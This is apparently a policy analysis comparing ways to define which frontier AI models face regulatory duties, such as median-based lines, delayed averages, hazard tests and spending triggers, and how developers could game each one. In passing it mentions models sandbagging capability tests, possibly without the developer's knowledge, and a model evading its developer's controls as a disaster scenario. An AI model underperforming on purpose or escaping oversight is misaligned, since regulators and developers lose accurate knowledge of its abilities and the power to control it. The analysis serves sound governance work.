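### The median of the top three developers

A regulator could rank developers by their best models and measure from the median score of the top three. If the best models from L, A and B score 160, 152 and 146, the median is 152 and the line is 10 points lower, at 142. If L then discloses its model that scores 170, the median is still 152.

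| What happens | Line from the best model | Line from the median |
|---|---|---|
| L hides its 170 model | 150, covers L and A | 142, covers L, A and B |
| L reveals it | 160, covers L | 142, covers L, A and B |
| L hides it, and A reveals a new model at 158 | 150, covers L and A | 148, covers L and A |
| L hides it, and A's 152 model scores only 149 | 150, covers L | 139, covers all four |
| L hides it, and someone wrongly reports a foreign model at 175 | 165, covers none of the four publicly known models | 150, covers L and A |

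The median rule makes it much harder for A to escape by sandbagging. A needs to lose just over 2 points under the ordinary rule, but would have to score below 136 under the median rule, because the line falls along with A's score until B becomes the middle developer.

But A now has the power L had. It can keep B subject to its duties by hiding the 158 model, and bring C into scope by scoring 150 or less. L's hidden model would matter again if A launched a model that scored 165, because the median would be 160 with L's 170 model hidden and 165 with it known.

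Two of the top three could work together to move the line. L could also let a friendly company sell L's 160 model under another name. The top three scores would then be 160, 160 and 152, and the rule would no longer cover B. To prevent this, the rule should count models built from the same weights only once. The median rule also covers B, which the ordinary rule does not. A regulator who didn't want that could reduce the distance to 2 points, which puts the line back at 150.

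### A line that never falls

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes compute thresholds that are intended to rise over time so that they affect only a few frontier systems. A rule could go further and forbid lowering the thresholds.

A line that can't fall matters if the reference set contains only models on sale. L could start selling its 170 model in July, which would free A, and withdraw it in September, just before A's busiest season. If the line can't fall, it stays at 160 after the withdrawal and A remains free. This doesn't stop L from withholding the model before July, when the line hasn't risen yet.

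It also makes mistakes permanent. If a contaminated benchmark gave the 170 model a score of 182, the line would rise to 172, above L's best model, and stay there after testers corrected the score. An exception for corrections would fix this, but companies would then argue about what counts as a correction.

Legislators could instead make the duties permanent once a model is covered. The duties on A's 152 model would then continue after L revealed the 170 model, which makes sense if A's model is still dangerous. But L would need to hide its model only briefly. If L waited until the day after A's launch to announce the 170 model, A would have duties for its own model as long as A sold it.

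### A delayed or averaged line

Suppose the best model on sale a year ago scored 144, and the rule covers any model that scores higher. Then L, A and B have duties today, whatever L does with its 170-point model.

L's decision affects next year's line. If the rivals improve by 1.3 points a month, B will be at about 169 and C at about 163 in July of next year. If L starts selling its 170 model this July, the line next July will be 170 and neither B nor C will have duties. If L hides the model, the line will be 160 and both will have duties. (A, at about 175, is covered either way.) Each month of hiding therefore loses L a month of sales now and puts duties on those two rivals for a month a year later, which is usually not worth it for L.

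Averaging works faster. If the public frontier was at 148, 152, 156 and 160 in the last four quarters, the average is 154. Next quarter it will be 159.5 if L reveals the 170 model and 157 if it doesn't, so L's choice moves the line by 2.5 points instead of 10, and A is covered either way. The full effect of L's choice arrives only after four quarters. An average also removes the incentive to time a launch around a measuring date. Under the quarterly snapshot that Kumar and Manning sketch, launching on 2 April instead of 31 March would postpone a change in the line by three months.

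Both methods put the line further below the current frontier when progress is fast, so they cover more models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a twelve-month delay in its definition. According to its *Our mission*, the definition is intentionally broader than the current state of the art so that more companies can contribute to the Forum's work. That is a reasonable way to choose members, but a regulator who copied the definition would also cover models behind the state of the art.

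### Confidential reports and a published cut-off

Developers could report the scores of all their models, including hidden ones, to a regulator who publishes only the line. In the example, the regulator announces 160 and A's duties end, but the announcement reveals the hidden score of 170.

Using the median solves most of this problem, because a published line of 142 reveals only a score of 152, which A has already made public. The regulator could also wait some months before announcing a change.

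*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a related scheme in which a single auditor tests several developers' models. If one model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the auditor tells the other developers, and all of them pause similar work. The auditor's contracts would have to allow it to share the result. Alaga and Schuett think using a third party could avoid some of the antitrust problems of competitors coordinating directly.

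Confidential reporting works only if developers report accurately and completely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that European, American and British oversight regimes all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. None of the three has an independent technical way to check that the figures are right or that developers have disclosed every relevant run. Test scores are harder to check than compute. Secrecy also prevents A from challenging the result. If L reports 160 and conceals 170, A takes on duties it shouldn't have and can't see why.

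### Penalties for false reports

A fine deters a false report when

p × P > G

where p is the chance that auditors catch it, P is the fine and G is what the company gains. Suppose L hides its model for six months and gains $5 million a month from A's paperwork, or $30 million in total. If auditors catch one false report in five, a fine above $150 million is enough. If the duties delay A's next model and L gains $100 million a month, the fine has to exceed $3 billion. A cap like the AI Act's, at 3% of worldwide turnover, would allow only $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion.

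The chance of detection is probably low at the moment. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, of which only the highest allows auditors to rule out materially significant deception. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible and recommend the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art.

Auditors also have to distinguish a lie from a poor test. A law could make this easier by requiring companies to report every score they obtain, with the test harness and settings, and making it an offence to leave any out. Companies might respond by running fewer tests. Leniency for the first company to confess works against collusion, and helped expose the European carmakers' agreement, but it doesn't work against a company that acts alone. Fines can't deter a model from underperforming without its developer's knowledge,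 although the threat of one could make the developer check for this more carefully.

### Fixed hazard tests

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* distinguishes thresholds based on the developer, the cost, the model and the model's impact, such as its number of commercial users. A rule can use any of these without referring to a rival.

A rule based on a fixed hazard test imposes duties on any developer whose model can do something dangerous. Suppose the danger begins at a score of 150. L and A already have duties, and L can hide only its own by keeping its 170 model secret. If scores rise 1.3 points a month, B will have duties in about three months and C in about eight. No developer's duties end because a competitor has pulled ahead.

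Anthropic has proposed a test like this to Congress. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* describes a draft under which the government could block a model only if a disaster was both foreseeable and imminent. A disaster would mean over 50 people dead or badly hurt, or losses above $1 billion, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours to report such a risk, and the department would have to ask a federal judge to stop the model. This threshold is meant for emergencies and is much higher than the one at which a company should start testing.

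Anterola and colleagues tried to calculate such a limit. They estimate expected harm as

attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

for each kind of attack, subtract the harm that would occur without AI, and adjust for how freely people can use the model. For cyberattacks with publicly accessible AI, they get about $68 billion a year in extra harm, far above their $1 billion reference point. Most of the inputs are their own illustrative guesses, and the estimate of worldwide cybercrime behind them runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They are confident only that public access exceeds $1 billion. Whether access for vetted customers does so depends on the assumptions. For biological weapons they couldn't set a limit at all, because they found no test that covers the whole process, has wide acceptance and still has room for higher scores.

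When a hazard test triggers regulation, developers can sandbag the test or choose not to look for hazards. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that such a trigger gives developers "perverse incentives" to avoid investigating and disclosing dangerous properties. Mandatory outside testing would help, but the law would need some other way to decide which developers to test.

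Anterola and colleagues' rule for AI that speeds up AI research compares a company with its own past. Extra precautions would start when the company's scores had risen at least five times as fast as a baseline trend over at least three months. The baseline has to cover a fixed period, because steady acceleration would otherwise raise the trend and the company might never exceed it. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores rose from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 161 for Mythos Preview in 134 days. That is 44 points a year, 2.7 times the baseline of 16. A rival can't influence this result, but the company can if the rule uses release dates. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview 134 days later, the ratio would have been 1.3.

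### Triggers based on spending or compute

Ball and Ramakrishnan want duties to depend on the company. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Suppose L spends $20 billion, A $6 billion, B $2 billion and C $400 million. L, A and B have duties for everything they do, including the hidden 170 model, regardless of test scores.

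Supporters of regulating companies whose spending exceeds a set figure, rather than individual models, argue that frontier companies and their budgets change much more slowly than models do, so legislators would rarely need to update the figure. Regulators also wouldn't have to decide what counts as a new model. A covered company would report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in anything it was training, storing or deploying, and again before any decision likely to bring a substantial capability gain. Company-wide duties can also cover dangers that don't come from any one model, such as poorly guarded research secrets or a saboteur on the staff. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* also notes that regulating firms could cover all their models, whether internal or public.

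B could try to escape the rule by splitting into three companies that spend about $667 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic, for example through common-control tests in banking. They add that an attempt would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. Moving costs into a category that the law doesn't count might be harder to spot.

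Training compute gives companies more ways out. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or failed runs that had to restart. They also ask how to treat an efficient new model whose design came from an older, covered one. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways of reaching frontier capability below a training-compute threshold, drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos:

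- fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model
- reusing parts of existing models
- expanding an existing model
- spending unusually large amounts of compute when the model runs

A spending trigger's main weakness is that it misses dangerous developers that spend little. If C steals L's 170 model, it can have the best model in the world on a budget of $400 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous capabilities might spread to many companies well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer, but they maintain that the companies at the frontier would still need their own rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests making access to the latest chips conditional on accepting oversight. That might catch a newcomer planning a large training run, but not a thief who needs only enough chips to run the model.

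### A fixed floor with a relative line above it

A law can combine the two approaches, for example by giving basic duties to every developer above 145 and extra duties to those within 10 points of the best known model. L, A and B would always have the basic duties. L could keep A under the extra duties by hiding its 170 model, but couldn't affect anything else. If A's basic duties cost $15 million a month and its extra duties cost $5 million, L's choice would change only the $5 million. Using the median for the extra duties instead, with a distance of 2 points, would cover L and A whether or not L disclosed anything.

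A rule is harder to escape when its conditions are joined by "or" rather than "and", because a developer then has to avoid meeting every condition instead of just one. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the policy framework behind Anthropic's draft uses both, and would cover developers that train very large models and also have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. Brundage and colleagues suggest several thresholds, any of which would be sufficient, partly to catch specialised models that do badly on general tests.

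A floor also protects against an agency that does nothing. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency set a new compute threshold from 2027, but would have kept the original in force until the agency acted.

The drawback is that the floor covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will be above the European threshold by the end of 2028. The basic duties, such as securing the weights and reporting incidents, therefore have to be cheap to comply with. Brundage and colleagues mention that regulators with enough expertise could also exempt harmless models quickly.

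### Whether to keep relative lines

Maldonado's August 2026 article makes the best recent case for a definition that changes over time. Maldonado notes that when the Biden administration chose a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, no model on the market had reached it. As more models pass a fixed threshold, developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk pay for audits and reports. Others derive small, capable models from large ones and stay below the threshold. Maldonado therefore proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation keep a capability-based definition up to date with industry's advice.

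An agency is harder to manipulate than a formula because it can use judgment. Suppose the Center sets the line at 150 and L then reveals its 170 model. The Center could decide that a model at 152 is still dangerous and keep the line at 150, so L couldn't be sure that hiding or revealing anything would change A's duties. But the Center would depend on the developers for much of its information. Recent American court decisions have also made it easier to challenge an agency's definitions, which would slow updates.

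Comparing models with each other has two other advantages. Nobody can yet write a good hazard test for biology, and unfamiliar dangers will probably appear first in the strongest models, so a model's relative position helps regulators decide which models to examine before they know which dangers to test for. A relative threshold also covers C and its stolen model, which a spending trigger misses.

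The argument for abandoning relative thresholds is that a secret, exaggerated or mistaken high score ends duties for models the public is already using, even though those models are no less dangerous than before. The developers who lose their duties can't check the score, and the developer who reported it may have had a reason to exaggerate. A fixed test or spending threshold can be badly chosen, but one company's score can't loosen it for another.

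The regulator's smaller workload under relative lines is also less of an advantage than it seems. Kumar and Manning forecast about 15 models a year near the frontier, which would be much easier to manage than hundreds above a fixed line. But Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier, and a regulator could supervise those companies without estimating F.

The case against a relative threshold is stronger when the threshold can end a duty that protects the public. It is much weaker when the threshold only decides who gets extra attention, such as which companies must take embedded evaluators first, because an error would misdirect some inspectors but leave the basic safeguards in place. Congress could still choose either approach. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what shape Congress's work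 on AI will take after the midterm elections.

### The designs compared

The table assumes that regulators leave state systems out of F unless noted. Under all these designs, a secret state model would itself escape the duties unless a separate law covered it.

| Design | Withholding | Early release | Sandbagging | Collusion | Secret state systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best public model | L can keep A covered | Can free L's older model | A escapes by losing just over 2 points | Unnecessary, since L can act alone | If counted, a false 175 moves the line by 15 points |
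| Count from end of training | Stopped if the regulator knows of the model | Stopped | Open | L can overstate a hidden score to free an ally | As above |
| Median of the top three | L has no effect, but A can burden B | No effect while L leads | A must lose over 16 points to escape, but can bring in C by losing 2 | Two of the three can move the line | If counted, a false 175 moves the line by 8 points |
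| Line that never falls | Open | Frees older models for good | Open | Stops withdrawals agreed to lower the line | If counted, a false report has a permanent effect |
| Delayed or averaged line | Mostly unprofitable | Little immediate effect | Open | Has to last for months | Time to correct a false report |
| Confidential reports | Stopped if reports are honest | No effect if hidden models already count | Open | Hard for rivals to detect | Cleared officials could count their own country's models |
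| Penalties | Deterred if p × P > G | Deters false high scores | Deters developers, not models | Leniency can expose it | No effect on foreign states |
| Fixed hazard test | Hides only L's own duties | No effect on others | The main weakness | Companies could agree not to look | Can't move the line |
| Spending trigger | No effect | No effect | No effect | Companies could divide spending between them | Can't move the line |
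| Fixed floor plus relative line | Affects only extra duties | Affects only extra duties | Can avoid both sets if the floor uses test scores | Affects only extra duties | If counted, can affect only extra duties |
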